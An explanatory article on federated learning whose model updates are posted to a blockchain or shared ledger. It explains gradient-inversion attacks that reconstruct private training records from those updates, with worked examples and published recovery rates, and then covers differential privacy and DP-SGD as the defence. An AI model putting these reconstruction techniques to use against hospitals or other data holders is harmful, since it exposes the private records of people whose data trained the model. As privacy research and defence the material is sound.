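# Differential privacy and the reconstruction of training data from model updates on a shared ledger

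## What does a shared ledger of model updates show, and to whom?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold but will not pool. Each party, such as a hospital, a bank or a phone owner, computes on its own machine how the model should change to fit its data better, then shares that change instead of the data. Usually a central server collects and combines the changes. Since 2018, researchers have also proposed removing the server and having the parties post their changes to a shared ledger, an append-only record such as a blockchain that all participants can read and none can alter. Each change is a long list of numbers from which an attacker can often reconstruct the training examples behind it. The usual formal defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that any one person's data can make only a limited difference to what others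 see.

### Training across several data holders

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple classifier for handwritten digits may have 7,850 of them, and a large language model may have tens of billions. Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is on a given example. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. In each step, the trainer averages the gradients over a small group of examples, called a batch, and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. If w is the parameters, g the averaged gradient and η the step size, the new parameters are w − ηg.

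McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and set out its basic loop. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server sends the current parameters to some or all of the clients, the participants that hold private data. Each client computes a model update from its own data and returns it, and the server combines the updates, a step known as aggregation, and applies the result to the model. In the plainest version client 1 sends the average gradient g₁ over its n₁ examples, client 2 sends g₂ over its n₂ examples, and so on, and the server weights each client by its share of the n examples in total:

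w′ = w − η · (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + …) / n

Sending one gradient per round makes training slow when clients have little upload bandwidth, so McMahan and colleagues let each client take many local steps before it reports. A client that goes through its 600 examples 20 times in batches of 50 takes 240 steps, and its model update is the total change in the parameters over those steps. Taking many local steps cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

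When the clients are companies or hospitals, there are typically between 2 and 100 of them, and each usually takes part in all of training, according to *Privacy-Preserving in Blockchain-Based Federated Learning Systems* (Sameera, Arazzi and colleagues, 2024). A client that takes part throughout exposes an update in every round.

McMahan and colleagues noted that an update cannot contain more information than the data from which the client computed it, and they expected it to usually contain much less. But they also noted that if the model's inputs are word counts, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words a user has typed. As a partial safeguard, they wrote that updates "can (and should) be ephemeral". The server has no reason to keep an update after applying it, and no need to know who sent it.

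### What the ledger adds

A shared ledger stores the model updates. In a blockchain, each participant holds a copy of the record, and new entries go into blocks that each include a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous block. Participants accept new blocks through a consensus procedure. Altering an old entry would change the fingerprints of all later blocks, and participants could detect the alteration by comparing copies.

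In *Blockchained On-Device Federated Learning*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2018) replaced the central server with a blockchain for two reasons. A malfunctioning server distorts every device's model, and ordinary federated learning does not pay clients for the data they contribute. In their system, BlockFL, each device downloads the newest block and computes the new global model itself, so it does not have to trust a server to do so correctly.

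In ordinary federated learning only the aggregator receives the clients' updates, but on a blockchain all qualified participants can retrieve them, as *A Systematic Survey of Blockchained Federated Learning* (2021) notes. It lists this as an advantage, arguing that more shared material makes for a better model. *A Survey on Blockchain-Based Federated Learning and Data Privacy* (Chhetri, Gopali and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a weakness, because these systems typically upload the updates as raw data, which attackers could exploit. Which participants qualify depends on the chain, since anyone may join a public chain but a private one admits only authorised nodes.

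Updates are also large, and every participant stores every block. In BlockFL, a block grows by one full update for each device. Many systems therefore keep the updates in off-chain storage and write only a pointer on the chain. A common choice is the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a peer-to-peer network that finds a file by the hash of its contents, so the hash serves as the pointer. This saves space but doesn't hide the updates, because a reader can take the hash from the chain, fetch the file and check that it is genuine. It does make the record somewhat less permanent. Sameera and colleagues describe IPFS as permanent storage, but a file disappears from it if no node keeps storing it. Even then, any reader who kept a copy can analyze it years later with better methods or compare updates from many rounds.

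### Raw updates, noisy updates, or only the sum

BlockFL is the clearest case of a ledger that exposes raw updates. The body of each block stores every device's own update, which consists of the device's new parameters and the gradient for each of its data samples. The block also records the device's computing time, which the miners (the nodes that assemble blocks) use to check the device's claim about how much data it has. Kim and colleagues thought this was safe because, they wrote, the raw data "cannot be derived" from such updates. Later work disproved this claim, which already fails for the linear regression they analyse. The gradient for one sample there is the sample's feature vector multiplied by the prediction error, so it is a scaled copy of the data.

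*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger system that also publishes each participant's update without noise. The system trained a language model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet links, with open participation and a blockchain called Bittensor for coordination. In each round a peer takes 30 local steps, which cover about 11.8 million tokens (word fragments) of text, and computes a pseudo-gradient, the difference between its starting and ending parameters. It keeps the 64 largest entries in each chunk of 4,096, compresses each to 2 bits, and uploads the result to a storage bucket whose location all participants can see. A validator scores the uploads, and everyone downloads the selected ones, an average of 16.9 per round. The pseudo-gradients never go onto the chain, so how long they last depends on the storage.

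There is little privacy at stake in this run. Its main phase used about 1.09 trillion tokens of public web text, and the peers download their assigned portions from common storage, so the examples behind an update are already open to everyone. Covenant-72B shows that publishing individual updates works at scale. If a group of hospitals ran the same protocol on patient notes, the published updates could expose private information. Compression would give the notes no formal protection, because it drops and rounds entries by a fixed rule, and differential privacy requires randomness. How far such a chain operates without a central authority is also disputed. Covenant AI, the company behind the run, announced in April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor and alleged that a co-founder still held authority over the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026).

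In a noisy-update design, each client adds noise to its update before anyone else sees it. In *PPBFL* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2024), clients perturb their local models and upload them to IPFS, while the chain holds only the hashes. The node that trained fastest fetches the files, averages them and perturbs the average. Clients also mix one another's hashes into their transactions and use ring signatures, which show that some member of a group signed without showing which one. A reader therefore has trouble telling which client uploaded which file, but can still read every file.

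PPBFL is a better example of the design than of a privacy guarantee. Its privacy proof rests on a step that multiplies each parameter's distance from a centre by one of two fixed factors. Any reader can compute that centre from the previous global model, so this step alone leaves a reader who knows the settings only two candidate values for each parameter.

In *Biscotti*, Shayan, Fung and colleagues (2018) keep individual updates off the ledger because, they write, storing them there would leak information "trivially". Each block instead holds the sum of the accepted updates, 35 by default, and the resulting model. It also lists a cryptographic commitment to each update, a value that fixes the update without disclosing it. Multiplying the commitments gives the commitment to the sum, so any participant can check the addition without seeing the individual updates.

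Some participants see more than the block contains. Each client masks its update with noise that other peers committed to before training began, and sends the result to a small verification committee, which rejects updates that look like sabotage. The client then splits the noise-free update into secret shares and distributes them over an aggregation committee, whose members add up their shares to recover the total. No single aggregator learns an update, but half the committee acting together can reassemble one. Shayan and colleagues calculate that if an adversary holds 30% of the stake (the credit that determines who gets picked), a committee of 26 keeps the chance of a hostile majority below 1%. Their experiments used three aggregators by default, for which the same formula gives a chance of about 22% in each round.

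The sum recorded on the ledger contains no noise, because Shayan and colleagues add up the original updates to keep the model accurate. When they ran a known attack on sums of this kind, it produced pictures of what a digit, or a woman's face, looked like on average in the training data. They concluded that summing protects individual examples but still reveals what a whole class looks like, and that only noise in the sum would prevent this.

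A ledger that shows only the sum of the model updates can hardly show less, because everyone needs the new model to continue training, and anyone can get the sum by subtracting the old model from the new one.

### Who might be reading

The weakest attacker is an outside reader, who can read the ledger but contributes nothing to it. On a public chain, anyone can be an outside reader. This reader still knows the training procedure and the parameters at the start of each round, so the main unknown is the training data.

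A curious participant follows the protocol but studies the record privately. It also knows its own data, update and noise, and can subtract its own contribution from a sum. In *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) studied networks without a server, where users send updates directly to their neighbours and see only their neighbours' updates. They showed that any user in such a network can become as powerful as the server it replaces. A ledger of raw updates shows every participant's updates to all the others, so there is no reason to expect it to protect privacy any better.

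Colluding participants pool what they know, and the largest possible coalition includes all clients but one. Li and colleagues assume this case, with the colluding nodes removing their own parameters from the global model to see what remains of the single honest node. With only two clients, each client already is such a coalition, though one may seem unlikely among a hundred independent hospitals. On an open network, a single party can also register under many names (a Sybil attack), which is why Biscotti ties influence to stake and why Shayan and colleagues assume that an adversary controls at most 30% of the peers.

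The table gives what these readers can work out about one client's update in one round, from the published record and their own contributions.

| What the ledger exposes | Outside reader | Curious participant | All clients but one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each raw update (BlockFL, Covenant-72B) | the update | the update | the update |
| Each noisy update (PPBFL) | the update with its noise | the update with its noise | the update with its noise |
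| Only the exact sum (Biscotti) | the sum of all updates | the sum of the others' updates | the update |

Noise in the sum would change the bottom row, but how much of it survives a coalition depends on who added it.

An attacker who proposes the model that the others train can affect what their updates reveal, as well as read them. Sameera and colleagues describe a "task publisher" who registers a training task on the chain and specifies the type of model, its initialisation and the number of rounds. The participants then download the model and train it. A malicious publisher can choose a structure or starting parameters that make honest clients' gradients reveal more than usual. Pasquini and colleagues call such attackers active, and they showed that an active user can steer what honest users compute even without being in the server's position. A ledger restrains the proposer to some extent.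 If anyone can recompute each later model from the public updates, the proposer cannot secretly give one victim an altered copy. This check does not cover the starting model, which in Biscotti comes in the first block from an authority that everyone has to trust.

Differential privacy uses two parameters, epsilon and delta, to limit how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. On a shared ledger, every participant can read the updates and nobody can erase them. The question is whether an (epsilon, delta) guarantee caps the chance that one of these attackers reconstructs a training example, and whether that cap is low enough to matter at a noise level that still leaves a usable model. Any such cap will hold only if the attackers have no access to the noise and the designers have correctly calculated how far one client's data can move the published numbers.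 Public updates and colluding participants make both conditions harder to meet.

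## How are training examples reconstructed from gradients?

A client computes its gradient from its data by a fixed procedure, and anyone who knows the model can often reverse part of that procedure. The simplest attack does so with a single division. Researchers usually assume the attacker is a curious server, but many of their attacks need only the update and the parameters at the start of the round. Every reader of a ledger that stores raw updates, such as BlockFL's, has both.

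### One example, one layer

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In a fully connected layer, each unit (a neuron) multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds one more number, the bias. For an input x of three numbers, a neuron with weights w and bias b computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Let c be the rate at which the loss changes as z changes. A small increase in w₁ changes z by x₁ times as much, while a small increase in b changes z by exactly the same amount. The gradient entries for this neuron are therefore

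weight gradient = c · x
bias gradient = c

and the weight gradient divided by the bias gradient equals x. The value of c depends on the later layers and on the example's label (the correct answer that the model should learn), but the attacker doesn't need to know it, because it cancels.

Suppose a client trains on one record with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and publishes gradients of (−0.08, −0.20, −0.36) for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. Each weight gradient is the matching record value multiplied by the bias gradient, so anyone who can read the update can recover the record by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient.

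The division fails if c is zero. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative values of z into zero, so a neuron with a negative z has no effect on the loss and its gradient entries are all zero. But a layer often has hundreds of neurons, and the attacker needs only one whose c is not zero. The position of the layer matters more. In the first layer, x is the training example itself, but in a later layer it is the output of the earlier layers, and the attacker still has to reconstruct the example from that output. Many image models begin with convolutional layers, which slide small sets of weights across the picture, and the division does not apply to those.

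### Why a batch is harder

Clients usually publish the average gradient over a batch. Suppose the batch also contains a second record, (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), for which c is 0.1 at the same neuron. Adding the two contributions gives (0, −0.19, −0.33) for the weights and −0.3 for the bias. Averaging halves both, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives about (0, 0.63, 1.10), which is four thirds of the first record minus one third of the second and matches neither.

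Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, showed that the ratio is always a mix of this kind, with weights that add up to one but may be negative. A mix can therefore fall outside the range of real data. If all values should lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can tell from the 1.10 that this is not a genuine record.

Each neuron mixes the records differently, so the update for a layer with 1,000 neurons can contain up to 1,000 different mixes of the same batch. Without noise, the number of independent mixes normally equals the number of records, so an attacker can infer the batch size. For a batch of 16 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the attacker can then search for 16 mixing coefficients per image instead of 3,072 pixel values.

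### Gradient matching

An attacker who has no formula can search for the data instead. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced this method. The attacker makes up a random dummy image and a random label, feeds them to the model and computes the gradient ∇W′ that they would have produced. The distance to the published gradient ∇W is

D = ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖²

The attacker then changes the dummy image and label slightly, in the direction that reduces D, and repeats. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, whereas ordinary training adjusts them to fit the data.

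Zhu and colleagues tested reconstruction from gradients on an image classifier with four datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to faces. After up to 1,200 steps, the dummy images matched the originals except for a few stray pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was below 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method that generated similar-looking images. For BERT, a language model, they searched over embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model, and then looked up the nearest word to each. After thirty steps, they had recovered nearly all of three sentences from a conference website.

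These results came under favourable conditions, on untrained networks with random weights. The search needs second derivatives, so Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smoother function and simplified the architecture. The attack worked for batches of up to 8 images and images of up to 64 by 64 pixels. They wrote that the attack could happen at any point in training, but Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2026), in *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser*, describe the original method as limited to randomly initialised networks. Trained networks typically produce smaller gradients, which makes reconstruction harder.

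A small D also does not prove that the attacker has found the original. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) point out in *GUIDE* that several inputs can fit the same gradient, and that the search often ends in a noisy image that fits well. Attacks after the earliest ones therefore also use knowledge of what real data look like. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues compared only the directions of the two gradients and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which made attacks on trained networks possible. Others used statistics that some models store about their internal layers, or restricted the search to images that a generative model can produce. For text, an attack called DAGER uses the structure of a language model's gradients and the model's fixed vocabulary, which gives the attacker a finite list of candidate words.

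Attacks that use generative models may produce a realistic image that is not the client's. Baglin and colleagues criticise an earlier attack for this, because it produced convincing images of the right class but not the private ones. Their own attack uses a generative model only to make the dummy image more realistic, while the gradient still determines its content. They trained the generative model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and attacked classifiers for other image sets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, their reconstructions scored 0.62 for structural similarity, compared with 0.56 for the best earlier attack. Identical images score 1.

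Baglin and colleagues attacked updates made from several local steps, which are harder to match because the published change in parameters is no longer a gradient at any single point. They search the line between the client's starting and final parameters for a point where the gradient of the dummy data is roughly parallel to that change. An attacker can read both sets of parameters from a ledger of raw updates.

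Carletti and colleagues trained a model to clean up the images produced by an existing attack. They applied it to gradients from batches of 4 to 256 photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, and quality barely changed with batch size. For batches of 256, the model reduced the DreamSim distance, which tracks human judgements of likeness and is 0 for identical images, from 0.60 to 0.44. Structural similarity rose only from 0.35 to 0.36, so the images became more recognisable but were still not accurate copies. The attacker also needed photographs similar to the client's, which here came from another part of ImageNet.

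### Taking a batch apart exactly

Passive attackers, who only read what others publish, can now also recover whole batches exactly. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) borrows its method from erasure codes, which let a receiver rebuild a message from fragments that each combine several pieces of it. The receiver finds a fragment that contains a single piece and subtracts that piece from every other fragment that includes it. Some of those fragments then contain only one unknown piece, and the receiver repeats the process with them.

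In a ReLU network, neurons serve as the fragments, because each is active for only some examples in the batch. Suppose a second neuron is active only for the record (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). Dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers the record exactly. The attacker then tries each possible label and keeps the one that reproduces the published bias gradient. If no label fits, the candidate was a mix of records and the attacker discards it. With the record and its label, the attacker can compute the record's contribution to the first neuron's gradients, which is (−0.08, −0.20, −0.36) for the weights and −0.4 for the bias, and subtract it. This leaves (0.08, 0.01, 0.03) and 0.1, and dividing again gives the second record, (0.8, 0.1, 0.3).

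From a single gradient of a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer, this procedure recovered 99.7% of the images in ImageNet batches of 64 and 94.7% in batches of 128. In batches of 256 it recovered 17.5%, because the chain of subtractions stalled. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures, it recovered every image in batches of 128, but on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it recovered 48% in batches of 64 and 2% in batches of 128.

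Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi describe the network in these tests as "honestly trained", meaning that nobody tampered with it, but its first-layer weights were random, as they are when training begins. The tests are therefore good evidence about the first round on a ledger and weaker evidence about later rounds. The attack also requires a fully connected first layer and an update from a single step. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave extending it to several local steps for future work.

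Unusual examples in a batch were at greater risk, because the attack starts at neurons that respond to very few examples, and those examples tend to be unusual. In one batch of 256 images, the attack recovered 61, mostly atypical ones, before it stalled. If patient records behave the same way, unusual patients would lose their privacy first.

### When the attacker sets the parameters

An active attacker, who chooses the parameters that clients train from, can recover much more. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi changed the biases in the first layer so that the number of examples each neuron responds to followed a pattern that suits the subtraction. The attack then recovered 98% of ImageNet batches of 300, still from one gradient and without any sample of similar data. *ARES* (2026) describes another active attack for large batches that works on both convolutional and fully connected networks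 without changing their architecture.

Such attacks can return mixes of records that look real, and people can usually spot a false photograph but not a false row of census data. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with an attack that checks its own results over several rounds. The attacker gives many neurons the same weights but different biases, so that each responds to all records above a different threshold. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring neurons leaves only the "slice" of records between their thresholds. In the next round, the attacker cuts each slice into thinner ones and changes the weights of the last layer, which alters how much each record contributes. If every thin slice holds at most one record, the attacker can write the old slice as a combination of the new ones. If two records still share a slice, their relative contributions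 have changed between the rounds, so the old slice can't be written this way.

The test relies on the records in a slice being linearly independent and on the client using the same records each time. Under these conditions, the attack recovered all 2,048 records of a client's census data, including each person's income, in 11 rounds and confirmed them in the twelfth. An earlier attack of the same type had produced almost 1,000 correct records after four rounds, along with about 430 false ones that the attacker could not tell from the correct ones.

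Several local steps weakened the attack because the thresholds shift while the client trains. Over 30 rounds, it recovered 25% to 84% of 1,024 records, depending on the batch size and the number of passes over the data. False records also reappeared, up to about 180 in one setting.

This attack needs new manipulated parameters in each round, so participants who recompute the model on a ledger would notice it. But the attack that changes biases needs only one round, so an attacker could put the changes in the starting model. Participants could inspect that model before they train, though Diana and colleagues assume that clients do not.

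The following table compares the attacks on updates without noise. "Reader" means anyone with the update and the parameters.

| Attack | Who can run it | What the client publishes | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | reader | one gradient, untrained network | near-exact images, batches up to 8 |
| Bouros and Liavas | reader | one gradient, trained network | approximate images, much worse at 256 than at 128 |
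| Baglin and colleagues | reader with a generative model | change over several local steps | approximate images, worse as batches grow |
| Carletti and colleagues | reader with similar images | one gradient, trained network | recognisable images, batches up to 256 |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, passive | reader | one gradient, untrained first layer | 94.7% of 128 ImageNet images, exactly |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, active | whoever sets the starting model | one gradient | 98% of 300 ImageNet images, exactly |
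| Diana and colleagues | whoever sets the model each round | one full-batch gradient per round | all 2,048 income records, exactly |

Both teams that report exact recovery used 64-bit arithmetic. In practice, systems often send 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, and rounding errors accumulate as the attacker subtracts one record after another. Even at 64 bits, numerical errors prevented Diana and colleagues from recovering all of one dataset.

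### Larger batches, pruning and compression

Zhu and colleagues tested whether participants could stop these attacks by publishing less detailed gradients. Rounding the gradient to 16 bits did not help. Rounding it to 8-bit integers stopped their attack but lowered the model's accuracy from 76% to 54%. Pruning, which sets the smallest entries to zero, made the reconstructed images unrecognisable once they pruned more than about 20% of the entries. Other researchers had already compressed gradients more than 300-fold without losing accuracy, so pruning looked like a way to stop the attack while keeping the model accurate.

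Newer attacks have weakened that case. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, pruned 90% of the gradient of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Three older attacks, including the 2019 one, then produced images with a structural similarity to the originals of only 0.02 to 0.04. CI-Net, an attack that uses a generative network, still reached 0.85, compared with 0.99 without pruning. Pruning helped more with chest X-rays, where CI-Net fell from 0.95 to 0.36, and with ImageNet, where it fell from 0.65 to 0.11. The classifiers used an activation function that makes them easier to attack, so the scores may overstate the danger to an ordinary model. But they show that a defense that stops older attacks can fail against a newer one.

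Pruned gradients may still reveal a lot about the training data because so many entries survive. The classifier, a ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters, so pruning 90% of its gradient entries leaves more than a million, while a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Covenant-72B's compressed updates keep 64 of every 4,096 entries. This removes over 98% of the update but leaves about 1.1 billion entries for 11.8 million tokens of text, or roughly 95 per token. Compression alone therefore does not rule out reconstructing the text, though these counts don't show that anyone could do it, and none of the attacks above comes close to a batch of that size.

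Larger batches make most passive attacks harder. This also helps a ledger that records only the exact sum of client gradients, as Biscotti does, because if each client takes one step, that sum is the gradient of one large batch. But the batch size that an attacker can handle has grown from 8 in 2019 to 128 in 2026 for a passive attacker with exact recovery, and to 2,048 for one who controls the parameters. If clients take several local steps, an attacker also recovers a smaller share of records, but the share doesn't fall to zero.

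Batching protects a record only by mixing its gradient with those of the other records. An informed adversary, who knows every training record except the target, can compute the others' contribution and subtract it. The adversary then only has to reconstruct a single example from its own gradient, whatever the batch size.

Pruning and rounding also fail to protect a record from an informed adversary who has a list of candidates for it. Both follow fixed rules, so the same batch and parameters always produce the same update. The adversary can compute the update each candidate would have produced, apply the same pruning or rounding, and see which result matches what the client published. Two candidates may occasionally give the same result after rounding, but the rule doesn't guarantee this.

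Random noise changes this test because the same data no longer always produce the same update, and several candidates could have produced the one the client published. Some of the attacks above still work when the noise is small, so any guarantee has to specify how much noise the clients add.

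## What do epsilon and delta promise, and how does the promise weaken over training?

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same computation, one with a given person's data and one without. If both runs would publish any given result with nearly the same probability, the result can reveal little about that person, whatever the attacker does with it. Epsilon and delta measure how close the two probabilities are. Each further round of training on the same data can widen the gap between them.

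### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one privacy unit, which may be a single record or all the data of one client. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and publishes an output. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) is in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) is in E] + δ

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced the version without δ in 2006 as ε-indistinguishability, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a result that has a 20% chance without Alice's data has at most a 22.1% chance with it. Her data can therefore multiply the chance by at most about 1.1, and this limit rises to about 2.7 with ε = 1 and 81 with ε = 4.4.

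The probabilities come only from M's random choices. The definition makes no assumption about what the attacker knows, so it covers an informed adversary who has both S and S′ and is trying to learn which one M used. It also rules out any deterministic rule that depends on the data, such as pruning or rounding a gradient. If such a rule gives different outputs for two neighbours S and S′, the output for S has probability one under S and zero under S′, so the guarantee fails for every δ below one.

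The δ term allows for rare failures and should be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. Suppose a procedure picks one of the n records at random and publishes it in full. Changing one record affects the output with probability 1/n, so the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, yet every run exposes someone's entire record. Dwork and colleagues used this example to show why a small average difference between outputs isn't enough. For 100 clients, δ = 10⁻⁵ is a thousand times smaller than 1/n.

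Differential privacy still permits some inferences. In a 2017 version of the same paper, Dwork and colleagues describe an attacker who knows that Alice smokes and reads a differentially private study linking smoking to lung disease. The attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk, but would have concluded the same if she had stayed out of the study. Likewise, a differentially private system may still publish the average picture of a digit that Shayan and colleagues recovered from Biscotti's sums, as long as no single client has much influence on it.

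Neighbouring datasets S and S′ can differ either by the addition or removal of one unit or by a change in one unit's value. Replacing a unit amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε under the first convention implies one of 2ε under the second. The 2006 paper used replacement, and the 2017 version switched to adding or removing. Two systems that report the same ε may therefore offer different protection.

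### Noise that matches the sensitivity

Sensitivity is the most a published quantity can change between neighbouring datasets. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1.

The Laplace mechanism adds random noise y whose probability density is proportional to e^(−|y|/b), where b is the sensitivity divided by ε. A count has sensitivity 1, so for ε = 0.5, b is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. If the true count is 41 with Alice and 40 without, the density at a published value of 43 is proportional to e^(−2/2) = 0.37 with her in the data and e^(−3/2) = 0.22 without. The ratio is e^0.5 = 1.65. No output gives a larger ratio, because moving the centre of the Laplace curve by 1 changes its height by a factor of at most e^(1/b). The noise distribution is the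 same whether the hospital has 50 patients or 50,000, so the noise hardly matters for large counts but can exceed small ones.

For a list of numbers, the Laplace mechanism needs a limit on the sum of the absolute changes over the entries. This suits gradients poorly because a vector of length 1 with 7,850 entries, one for each parameter of the small digit classifier, can have absolute values that add up to √7850, or about 89. Private training almost always uses Gaussian noise, which only needs a limit on the ordinary (Euclidean) length of the change, here 1.

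### Gaussian noise

Suppose 100 clients train a model together for 100 rounds. In each round, each client's update has length at most 1, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 is added to every entry of the sum of the updates. Adding or removing one client moves the sum by at most 1. An attacker who knows every update but one can subtract the known updates from the published sum. Along the direction of the remaining client's update, the result comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. For an update of length 1, the curve is centred at 1 if the client took part and at 0 if it did not.

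At a published value y, the ratio of the two curves is e^((2y − 1)/200). It is 1.10 at y = 10 and 1.34 at y = 30, and it grows without limit as y increases. So no ε covers every output, and δ has to account for the rare extreme ones.

The formula in most textbooks, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, trace to a 2006 original and a 2014 improvement, sets the standard deviation of the noise at

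σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where Δ is the sensitivity. Its proof holds only for ε below 1, although the formula itself gives a number for any ε. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that for large ε the noise can't safely shrink as fast as 1/ε, because σ has to stay above Δ/√(2ε). They replaced the formula with an exact condition. Write μ for Δ/σ, the sensitivity measured in standard deviations of the noise. The smallest δ that goes with a given ε is then

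δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

The condition shows that the textbook formula can give too much noise or too little. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it sets σ to 4.8 times the sensitivity, when 3.7 times is enough. At ε = 10 and the same δ, it sets σ to 0.48 times the sensitivity, which gives a true δ of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the target. A system that uses the formula at a large ε may therefore provide a weaker guarantee than it claims.

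For the 100 clients, μ is 1/10 in a single round, and the exact condition gives ε of about 0.34 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

### Computation after publication

No computation on M's published output can weaken the guarantee. This property, called post-processing, follows from the definition. Suppose an attacker applies a function g to the output. The result falls in a set B exactly when the output falls in the set of values that g sends to B, and the definition already limits the probability of every set of outputs. If g makes random choices, the same argument applies to each of them.

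All reconstruction attacks on published updates are post-processing. An attacker may match gradients, run a generative model, or subtract one record after another, but if the (ε, δ) limit covers the updates, it also covers the result. Faster computers and better methods don't change this, which matters for a ledger whose readers have unlimited time. Extra information about the data doesn't change it either. The post-processing guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who learns something about the noise or sees another output computed from the same private data.

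### Adding up the rounds

Releasing more outputs from the same data weakens the guarantee. If a hospital published its patient count a thousand times with fresh noise each time, anyone could average the answers and get very close to the true count. Composition theorems bound how quickly the guarantee weakens as outputs accumulate.

Under basic composition, a procedure with (ε₁, δ₁) followed by one with (ε₂, δ₂) satisfies (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). The rule applies even when separate organisations publish results about overlapping groups of people. It also holds when each step depends on earlier outputs, as in training, where clients compute each gradient at the model parameters produced by previous rounds.

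Basic composition assumes that the privacy loss is as bad as possible in every round. In fact the loss varies with the noise, and some rounds point the attacker the wrong way. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove an advanced composition theorem. After k rounds at (ε, δ) each, the total δ is kδ + δ′ for any small δ′ the designer chooses, and the total epsilon is

ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

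The first term grows with the square root of the number of rounds. At ε = 0.01 per round, 100 rounds give a total ε of 1 by basic composition and 0.49 by advanced composition with δ′ = 10⁻⁵. The second term matters more when ε is larger. For the 100 clients, at ε = 0.34 per round, basic composition gives 34 and advanced composition gives 30, both with a total δ of about 0.001. Either figure would make the guarantee nearly worthless, since e^30 is about ten trillion.

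The true ε at that δ is about 3.1. Both theorems use only the pair (0.34, 10⁻⁵) for each round and ignore the shape of the Gaussian noise.

### DP-SGD

In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, McMahan and colleagues turned these tools into a practical training method, now called DP-SGD. Their privacy unit is one training example. Each training step goes as follows.

1. The trainer draws a random sample, including each example with a fixed probability q.
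2. It computes a separate gradient g for each sampled example and clips it, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the length of g and C is the clipping bound. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients. Because none is longer than C, adding or removing one example moves the sum by at most C.
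4. It adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum, divides by the expected sample size, and moves the parameters against the result. Abadi and colleagues write the standard deviation of the noise as σC, so their σ is a multiple of the clipping bound.
5. A privacy accountant, a procedure that keeps a running total of the privacy loss, adds the cost of the step. Training stops before the total exceeds a limit fixed in advance.

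Clipping is needed to limit the sensitivity that the noise is matched to, because a single unusual example can produce a gradient of any length. Too small a C distorts the direction of the average gradient, but raising C also increases the noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients, though the privacy loss from computing that median on private data would also have to be counted. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that computing a gradient for every example also takes much more time and memory than computing one for the whole batch.

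Clipping limits the change in the sum whatever the model's parameters are, so the guarantee also holds against an attacker who chose the starting model, as long as whoever clips and adds noise does so honestly.

Abadi and colleagues also improved the accounting. The privacy loss at an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two neighbouring datasets, and it varies from run to run with the noise. Their "moments accountant" tracks averages of the exponential of this loss, raised to different powers, instead of one (ε, δ) pair per step. The logarithms of these averages add up across steps and are converted to (ε, δ) only at the end. For the same training and noise, with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, the older method gave an ε of 9.34 and the moments accountant gave 1.26, an improvement that came entirely from the calculation.

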